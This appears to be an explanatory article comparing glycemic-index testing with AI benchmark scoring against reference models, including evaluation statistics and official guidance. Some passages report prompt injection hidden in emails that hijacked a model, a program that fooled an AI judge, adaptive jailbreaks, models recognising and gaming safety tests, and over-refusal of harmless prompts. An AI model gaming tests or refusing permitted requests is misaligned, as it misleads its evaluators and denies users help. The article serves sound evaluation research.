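Both formulas are approximations. Blood glucose doesn't rise in exact proportion to the amount of carbohydrate, and real users don't write the same prompts as MLCommons' suppliers. The AI formula also counts every failure equally, whether the answer is an insulting joke or usable instructions for a nerve agent. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a later version could grade answers by degree instead of marking each one as violating or not.

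### Effects that nobody measured

A food can lower blood glucose in an undesirable way, for example by making the body release a lot of insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. *Inconsistency between glycemic and insulinemic responses to regular and fermented milk products* (Östman, Liljeberg Elmståhl and Björck, 2001) scored the glucose and insulin responses to milk products against white bread. The milk products had GIs of only 15 to 30 but insulin scores of 90 to 98, almost the same as the bread's. Regulators in Canada and the European Union therefore require manufacturers to show that a lower glucose response doesn't come with a disproportionate insulin response before advertising it.

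An AI system can lower its violation rate by refusing harmless requests along with dangerous ones. A chatbot that refused everything would give no violating answers and earn an Excellent on AILuminate. MLCommons acknowledges that such a system is possible, because the benchmark doesn't measure usefulness, but considers it an outlier. A milder version is more plausible. Suppose the reference model has a violation rate of 1 percent. A system with a rate of 0.5 percent that refuses 40 percent of harmless questions would get a Very Good, while one with a rate of 1 percent that refuses 2 percent of them would get a Good, even though many buyers would prefer it.

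Some evaluations check whether models refuse harmless prompts. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) does the same on a larger scale, with 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and a separate set of toxic ones. Across 32 models, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation about 0.9). Because a good safety score often comes with this side effect, a refusal check is as necessary as the insulin check.

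AILuminate also does not assess whether medical advice is accurate, according to Ghosh and colleagues, so a wrong answer with a proper disclaimer can pass.

### Does a low GI lead to better health?

Large studies that follow people for years mostly find that those who eat low-GI diets have less disease. Jenkins, Dehghan and colleagues (2021), in *Glycemic Index, Glycemic Load, and Cardiovascular Disease and Mortality*, followed 137,851 people on five continents for a median of 9.5 years. They compared the fifth of participants with the highest-GI diets to the fifth with the lowest. Among people without heart disease at the start, the high-GI group had a 21 percent higher risk of dying or having a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke. Among those who already had heart disease, the risk was 51 percent higher.

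Jenkins, Willett and colleagues (2024) then pooled studies with more than 100,000 participants each in *Association of glycaemic index and glycaemic load with type 2 diabetes, cardiovascular disease, cancer, and all-cause mortality*. High-GI diets were associated with a 27 percent higher risk of type 2 diabetes and an 8 percent higher risk of death.

Skeptics doubt that the GI itself causes the difference. *Carbohydrate quality and human health* (Reynolds, Mann and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 185 long-term studies and 58 trials and found a clear benefit from dietary fiber. It found a smaller benefit, or none, from a low GI, and rated the evidence for that benefit as low or very low in certainty. Many low-GI foods, such as legumes, are also rich in fiber, and the people who eat them may differ in other ways that affect their health.

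A trial can separate these explanations by controlling what people eat. In *Effects of High vs Low Glycemic Index of Dietary Carbohydrate* (2014), Sacks, Carey and colleagues gave 163 overweight adults complete diets for five weeks at a time. The diets followed a healthy pattern, with a GI of about 65 in the high version and 40 in the low one. Lowering the GI didn't improve blood pressure or insulin sensitivity. When the diet was high in carbohydrate, lowering the GI reduced insulin sensitivity by 20 percent and raised LDL cholesterol by 6 percent.

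The two kinds of evidence don't directly contradict each other. Five weeks is too short to observe heart attacks, and changing the GI may matter less in a diet that is already healthy. The long studies observed actual disease but relied on food questionnaires. In the five-continent study, the researchers estimated the GI of each person's diet from only seven categories of carbohydrate food. The evidence supports the GI as a marker of diets associated with better health. It is much weaker on whether choosing a lower-GI version of a food, with everything else unchanged, prevents disease.

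### Do AI scores measure what their names suggest?

AI benchmarks have no equivalent of a study that follows 137,851 people for nearly ten years, so researchers have mostly examined the tests themselves. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Many were meant to measure something broad, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but lacked a clear definition of it, and only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. A system can therefore beat the reference on a "harmlessness" benchmark even though no one has established what the difference means.

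A high win rate alone doesn't prove that a system's answers are good. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that gave the same uninformative response to every prompt and got a win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, even with the correction for length. A human reader would have given it close to zero. The program was built to fool the AI judge, so its score doesn't mean that ordinary leaderboard scores are fake.

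Selective reporting can also raise scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest rating. If chance errors in the ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the published rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

Another way to check a score is to see whether a different test of the same ability gives a similar result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates AI models, did this for programming. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares an open-weight Chinese model with American ones on a public benchmark, where models fix reported problems in existing programs, and on a non-public one, where they rewrite a program in another programming language. Each score is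 the percentage of software checks that a model's code passed.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (non-public) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and 36 on PortBench. It fails 1.3 times as many checks as GPT-5.5 on the public test and 2.7 times as many on PortBench. Public problems can end up in training data, which inflates scores, and CAISI describes PortBench as free of this contamination. But the two tests also involve different work, and the two American models rank in opposite order on them. A score relative to GPT-5.5 on either test would be a poor guide to software ability in general.

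Safety scores can be just as specific to the test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of the ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software step by step. CAISI also tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. Publicly known attacks never succeeded, so an evaluator who used only those would have recorded a perfect score, but attacks that CAISI's software tailored to the model sometimes succeeded.

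AILuminate has a similar limit because its prompts are fixed in advance. In a preliminary experiment that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model under test. The success rate for getting harmful answers rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Attacks that worked against one system often worked less well against another, so a relative score based on fixed prompts may not predict which system would better resist a determined attacker.

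Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing safety tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models do. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

A relative score can mislead when the system and the reference differ in how often they recognize that they are being tested. Suppose both would break a rule in 6 percent of real conversations, but the system recognizes half of its tests and never breaks the rule in those, while the reference recognizes none. The system would have a measured rate of 3 percent and a relative score of 0.5, although it would be no safer than the reference in real conversations.

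### Official comparisons of Chinese and American models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are mainly comparisons. When it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but said it lagged behind the leading American ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was overall about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of roughly six months. It bases this on a scale fitted to results from many benchmarks.

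A score against a reference model helps show which AI system is ahead, but it is little help in judging danger, because a model six months behind the leaders could still be dangerous if the leaders were already dangerous six months ago.

CAISI and its British counterpart covered both questions when they tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 managed a full exploit, meaning an attack that lets the attacker run any code on the target. The leading American models managed it in 20 of 41 tasks. Yet the institutes also found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The owner of such a network gains little from knowing that other models are better at it. (The test network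 had no active defenders, so the result may overstate the threat to one that does.)

In CAISI's comparison of safeguards, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested the American models as their companies offer them, with extra filters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model. Even if GLM-5.2 refused about as often as an American model, the two might not be equally hard to misuse.

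A joint congressional report from the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns that the behavior and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." The report isn't neutral, since it argues for an American alternative to these models, but the results on GLM-5.2's refusals support the narrower point that one kind of test can miss what another finds.

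### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

A relative score is least adequate when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Suppose a developer's previous model had a 1 in 100 chance of causing one, and the new model has a 1 in 200 chance. The relative score would be 0.5, which is Very Good on AILuminate's scale, but few people would accept that risk just because the previous model's was higher.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore argues for absolute claims. One part covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The last claim still relies partly on comparison, because one reason Anthropic gives for it is its experience with earlier models. That experience supports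 the claim only if the earlier models were safe and the new one resembles them in the relevant respects.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

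The reason a model poses little risk matters as much as the finding that it does. If safety depends on models' limited abilities, it may disappear as they improve, even if each new model misbehaves only as often as the one before. A score relative to the previous model would stay at 1 and miss the added risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

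Absolute judgments can also be uncertain. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this conclusion inadequately supported. Most of the tests of whether models could work independently were saturated, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Saturation is a familiar problem with win rates, but tests with absolute scores can also run out of hard tasks.

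METR judged the August report more favorably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

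## What testing rules make scores against a reference more comparable?

The most useful rules limit errors in the reference's result, because every score depends on it. ISO's method for the glycemic index has several such rules, most with numerical limits. AI researchers have tested ways to choose a better reference model or do without one, and official guidance now recommends repeated trials and error margins.

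### ISO's six rules and their AI counterparts

Wolever and colleagues list six requirements that ISO included to make GI values more accurate and precise. The table pairs each requirement with the closest AI practice. These pairings are an analogy and do not come from any standard.

| ISO rule | Error it limits | AI counterpart | Status in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten people | One person's unusual responses | Several judges | Used by AILuminate and GDPval-AA |
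| At least two reference tests per person | A reference result that is high or low by chance | Repeated runs of the reference model, with their spread published | Guidance recommends repeated trials; publishing the spread is a proposal |
| Two fasting samples | A wrong starting level | Measuring how often the judge flags safe answers | Partly used by AILuminate |
| Glucose assay with a CV under 3.6% | An imprecise instrument | Repeated verdicts on the same answers, with a limit on how often they change | Arena-Hard repeats verdicts in swapped order; the limit is a proposal |
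| Mean CV of the reference tests of 30% or less | Erratic reference results | A maximum spread for the reference model | Proposal |
| Exclusion of scores more than 2 standard deviations from the mean | Freak results and selective deletion | A rule for discarding runs, written in advance | Guidance recommends planning in advance; a fixed cutoff is a proposal |

Averaging results from ten people in a glycemic index test reduces the effect of any one person's quirks, but averaging scores from a panel of AI judges helps only if the judges have different biases. If three of five judges come from the same model family and each adds 5 points to the win rates of that family's models, the panel's average is still 3 points too high. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from the network of government AI institutes, suggests using several judges, measuring how often they agree, and comparing a representative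 sample of their verdicts with human verdicts.

The most direct rule to copy is running the reference more than once. Suppose a reference model answers AILuminate's 1,000 prompts for one hazard three times and gives 16, 20 and 24 violating answers. A system with 10 violating answers would score 0.63 against the first run, which is Good, and 0.42 against the last, which is Very Good. This spread is plausible because chance can give a count of 20 a standard deviation of up to about 4.5.

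AILuminate uses the worse of two reference results, which adds another error. If both reference models average 20 violating answers with that standard deviation, the worse of two single counts averages about 22.5. Every system would then look about 11 percent safer than it would against a reference of 20. Averaging several runs of each model before picking the worse average would reduce this error.

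On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, an unusually poor answer in the stored reference file helps all the systems on that prompt, so it distorts their win rates more than their rankings.

Repeated runs cost money, but evaluators may not need many. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a statistical method for estimating one system's performance from repeated attempts at a set of tasks. The method's estimates from 5 trials per task closely followed those from 80 trials.

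### How much may the reference vary?

In the 2019 study, the three laboratories' reference tests had average CVs of 14.5, 23.0 and 28.0 percent, all within ISO's limit of 30 percent. At a CV of 30 percent, the mean of three glucose tests has an error of 17 percent (30 ÷ √3) for one person and about 5.5 percent for a group of ten. That adds an error of about 3 points to a GI of 60. With only two tests per person, it would be 4 points.

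If the average is too high, ISO lets the laboratory delete one outlying reference result for each person who took three tests. This can change a score considerably. In the earlier example with reference glucose areas of 160, 200 and 360, a food with an area of 150 scored 62.5. Without the 360, it would score 83.

AI benchmarks may need a stricter limit on the reference's CV than ISO's 30 percent. In the agent test that one team ran 23 times, the failure rate ranged from 23.2 to 42.1 percent, with a CV of roughly 17 percent. That is within ISO's limit, yet a system's relative score would be 1.8 times as high against the best run as against the worst. Evaluators can respond by running the reference more times, which is easier with a model than with volunteers, who have to fast overnight before each test.

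ISO also requires laboratories to run the reference tests within a three-month period around the food test, which leaves less time for a volunteer's body to change. AI services can also change. NAAIMES warns that the same model's abilities may differ between providers, and that a faulty setup can make a model perform worse without obvious signs. It advises evaluators to record the model version, provider and settings. Testing the reference and the system in the same period would guard against some of these changes.

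### Errors in the instrument

The rules on fasting samples and the glucose assay both limit error in the fasting level. Laboratories subtract that level from every later reading, so an error in it shifts the whole curve. An assay with a CV of 3.6 percent has an error of about 0.18 mmol/L at a fasting level of 5 mmol/L. Over 120 minutes, that changes the area by about 22 mmol·min/L, or 14 percent of the food's area of 150 in the first worked example. Averaging two fasting samples reduces the error in the area to about 15 mmol·min/L.

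The judge's false alarms play a similar role in AI tests. If a judge misses no violations, evaluators can remove the false alarms with

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate).

In the earlier example, a judge that flagged 1 percent of safe answers measured violation rates of 2.98 and 1.99 percent. The formula recovers the true rates of 2 and 1 percent, which give the correct relative score of 0.5. MLCommons also measures its judge's errors and uses them to calculate error bands.

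NAAIMES also mentions prediction-powered inference, which handles missed violations as well. People check a sample of the answers, and evaluators calculate

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose the judge flags 4 percent of all answers. In a sample that people also check, the judge flags 4.2 percent and people flag 5.2 percent, so the corrected rate for all answers is 5 percent. Evaluators need separate samples for the reference and the system, because a judge may miss more violations in one model's answers than in the other's.

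In 2019, the laboratories analyzed all of a person's samples from one morning in the same assay run. If the instrument read 0.2 too high throughout, subtracting the fasting level removed the error. Evaluators get some of the same protection by using the same version of the judge to assess both the system's answers and the reference model's.

### Which results may evaluators discard?

A fixed rule for outliers keeps laboratories from deleting whichever results they dislike. In the 2019 study, the laboratories excluded 12 of about 258 individual scores, or 5 percent. In a normal distribution, about that share of values falls more than two standard deviations from the mean, so the rule probably removes some sound measurements along with the faulty ones.

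AI evaluators face similar choices when software crashes or a model's answer gets cut off. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, which means writing down and approving the experiments before testing begins. But ISO's cutoff would be a poor rule for safety tests, because a rare answer with usable instructions for a weapon may be the most important result. One extreme response matters little in a GI, which is an average. NAAIMES advises evaluators to consider worst-case figures when assessing risk.

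### Choosing a reference model, or avoiding one

After finding that the strongest models make poor references, Don-Yehiya and colleagues turned their results into a series of steps:

1. If there is a natural baseline, use it. For example, compare a new training method with the existing method it modifies, and draw no conclusions about other pairs.
2. If there is no natural baseline and there are at most three models, compare every pair. Three models form three pairs, so this takes no more comparisons than testing each one against an outside reference.
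3. With four or more models, decide whether you need a full ranking. If only certain pairs matter, compare those and report their win rates.
4. For a full ranking, choose a reference of middling strength, check it on a small sample, and report its share of informative comparisons.

An evaluator may not know which model ranks in the middle. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest using similar leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest candidates. They also tested a quick check with 10 prompts and a random selection of models. With at least three models, the estimated informative shares of the 22 candidate references correlated above 0.86 with the shares from all 750 prompts. With at least eight models, the correlation was above 0.91. The check consistently placed the strongest and weakest models among the bottom three references.

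Comparing all 22 models with each other on 10 prompts takes 2,310 comparisons, about a seventh as many as a full run against one reference. That is a modest amount of work to avoid a reference like o3.

Whether a reference model is middling depends on which models are being tested. A good reference for small models would lose to nearly every leading model, so the researchers advise switching to a stronger reference as models improve. Evaluators who do this need to link the old and new scales to compare scores from different years.

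### How many prompts are enough?

The earlier figure of 617 informative prompts was for a lead of 55 to 45. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many are needed for larger leads. They used a sign test, which counts how often each model gets the better verdict against the reference, and allowed a 5 percent chance of finding a lead when the models are equal.

| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as reference | Total with o3 as reference |
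|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

For small leads, the second column is close to

informative prompts needed = 1.54 ÷ (share − 0.5)².

Halving the lead quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. Detecting a 51–49 split takes about 15,400 informative prompts, which means about 25,000 prompts in total even with o3 Mini as the reference. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, enough to detect a 60–40 split but not to reliably detect a 55–45 one.

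These figures assume a one-sided test, in which the evaluator predicts beforehand which model is better. A two-sided test, which allows for either model being better, needs about 783 informative prompts to detect a 55–45 split, or roughly 1,280 to 1,740 prompts in total.

Evaluators need somewhat fewer prompts if they use the strength of each verdict. A sign test treats a slight loss and a clear loss to the reference the same, while the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives more weight to larger differences. In simulations with an average reference, the Wilcoxon test needed 930 prompts to detect a lead of about 5 points, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. The reduction depends on stronger assumptions about the data, and 930 prompts is still more than Arena-Hard has.

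### Tournaments and several references

A round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, removes the dependence on one reference. Xu and colleagues ran one and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to the results. They counted the judge's probabilities as fractions of a win, so preferences of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 on three prompts added up to 1.5 wins, instead of the 2 wins that rounding each preference would give. The table shows how well the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

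| | One reference: tau (reversed pairs) | Tournament: tau (reversed pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Without length correction | 0.632 (35 of 190) | 0.684 (30 of 190) |
| With length correction | 0.821 (17 of 190) | 0.863 (13 of 190) |

The tournament put four or five more pairs in the same order as the human ranking. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers did this for 17 or 18 pairs and required no extra comparisons. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore correct known biases in the judge before running a tournament.

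The cheaper matching scheme that Xu and colleagues propose for adding a model works like guessing a number by repeatedly halving the range: each result narrows down where the new model belongs, and the next opponent comes from that part of the list. With M models on the list, the number of opponents is

log₂(M), rounded up.

That is 7 opponents for a list of 100 models and 10 for a list of 1,000. The researchers did not apply the length correction when they compared the scheme with the full tournament.

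Testers can also use several references and combine the results. In the earlier example with code and prose, A had win rates of 100 and 50 percent against the two references, and B had 50 and 100. Both average 75 percent, which matches their tie in a direct comparison.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the effect of adding references. They started with one random model as the reference and added more until all 22 models served as references, repeating this in 40 random orders. Average agreement with the all-pairs ranking was a tau of 0.92 with one reference, and it rose and became steadier as they added more. With all 22, the two rankings are the same by definition, so tau is 1.

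Using the strongest model, o3, as the reference gives only 0.82. A typical reference raises this by 0.10 without requiring more comparisons. Using all 22 references instead of one typical reference adds at most another 0.08 and takes more than ten times as many comparisons.

The table gives the number of comparisons on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count 16,500 comparisons for one reference, including 750 of the reference with itself.

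| Method | Ranking 22 models | Adding a 23rd |
|---|---|---|
| One reference | 16,500 | 750 |
| Three references | 45,000 | 2,250 |
| Matching scheme | Needs an existing ranking | 3,750 |
| All pairs | 173,250 | 16,500 |

Showing each pair to the judge in both orders doubles these numbers. For a one-time ranking, a well-chosen reference is usually the most efficient choice. For a leaderboard that keeps growing, the matching scheme is a reasonable compromise, because each new model is compared with several others of similar strength and no single reference has to remain suitable for years.

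### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies have begun to write down practices for AI testing. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. It describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The NAAIMES guidance, which UK AISI announced in July 2026 as the network's first, builds on the draft.

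NAAIMES asks evaluators to report standard errors or another measure of uncertainty, and to choose the number of prompts with a power analysis, like the one behind the table of sample sizes. It recommends comparing results with a human or AI baseline where that suits the purpose. Baselines for comparing AI with other approaches, it says, "should themselves be statistically robust". Unlike ISO, it sets no minimum number of trials or maximum spread. Testing budgets differ widely, and NAAIMES considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice.

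A second NIST publication, summarized in NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. One model can be significantly better than another on the benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show the same for all similar questions. A report that a system beats the reference should therefore state whether the claim covers only the benchmark's questions or all similar ones.

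The distinction also helps evaluators decide whether to repeat questions or add new ones. For accuracy on similar questions,

standard error = √((variance between questions + variance within questions ÷ trials per question) ÷ number of questions).

Variance between questions is high if a model does much better on some questions than on others, and variance within questions is high if it gives both right and wrong answers to the same question on different attempts.

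| | Variance between questions | Variance within questions | Standard error, 1 trial | Standard error, 5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Inconsistent model | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.6 points | 1.7 points |

Repeated trials help the second estimate much more than the first, which needs more questions. NIST found a similar contrast between two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. The models answered each question more consistently on puzzles about tables of data than on puzzles about logical fallacies, but their performance varied more between questions on the table puzzles.

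To avoid tuning a system to the test, NAAIMES recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings use 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and keep the rest for the final score. But on a benchmark with 750 prompts, that leaves 150 to 225, too few to detect a 60–40 split reliably even with o3 Mini as the reference. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a larger benchmark could reserve more prompts for the final test.

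Tuning can also make a relative score unfair. NAAIMES says evaluators should always score answers the same way, but may adapt prompts to each model if they want to measure its best performance. If they tune the prompts for a new system and leave the reference with its default prompts, part of the system's lead will come from the extra tuning. Spending equal effort on tuning both would reduce this advantage.

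The NAAIMES guidance mainly covers tests of ability. It excludes tests of how models tend to behave and tests of safeguards, including whether models refuse harmful requests. AILuminate, the benchmark most like the glycemic index, is therefore largely outside its scope.
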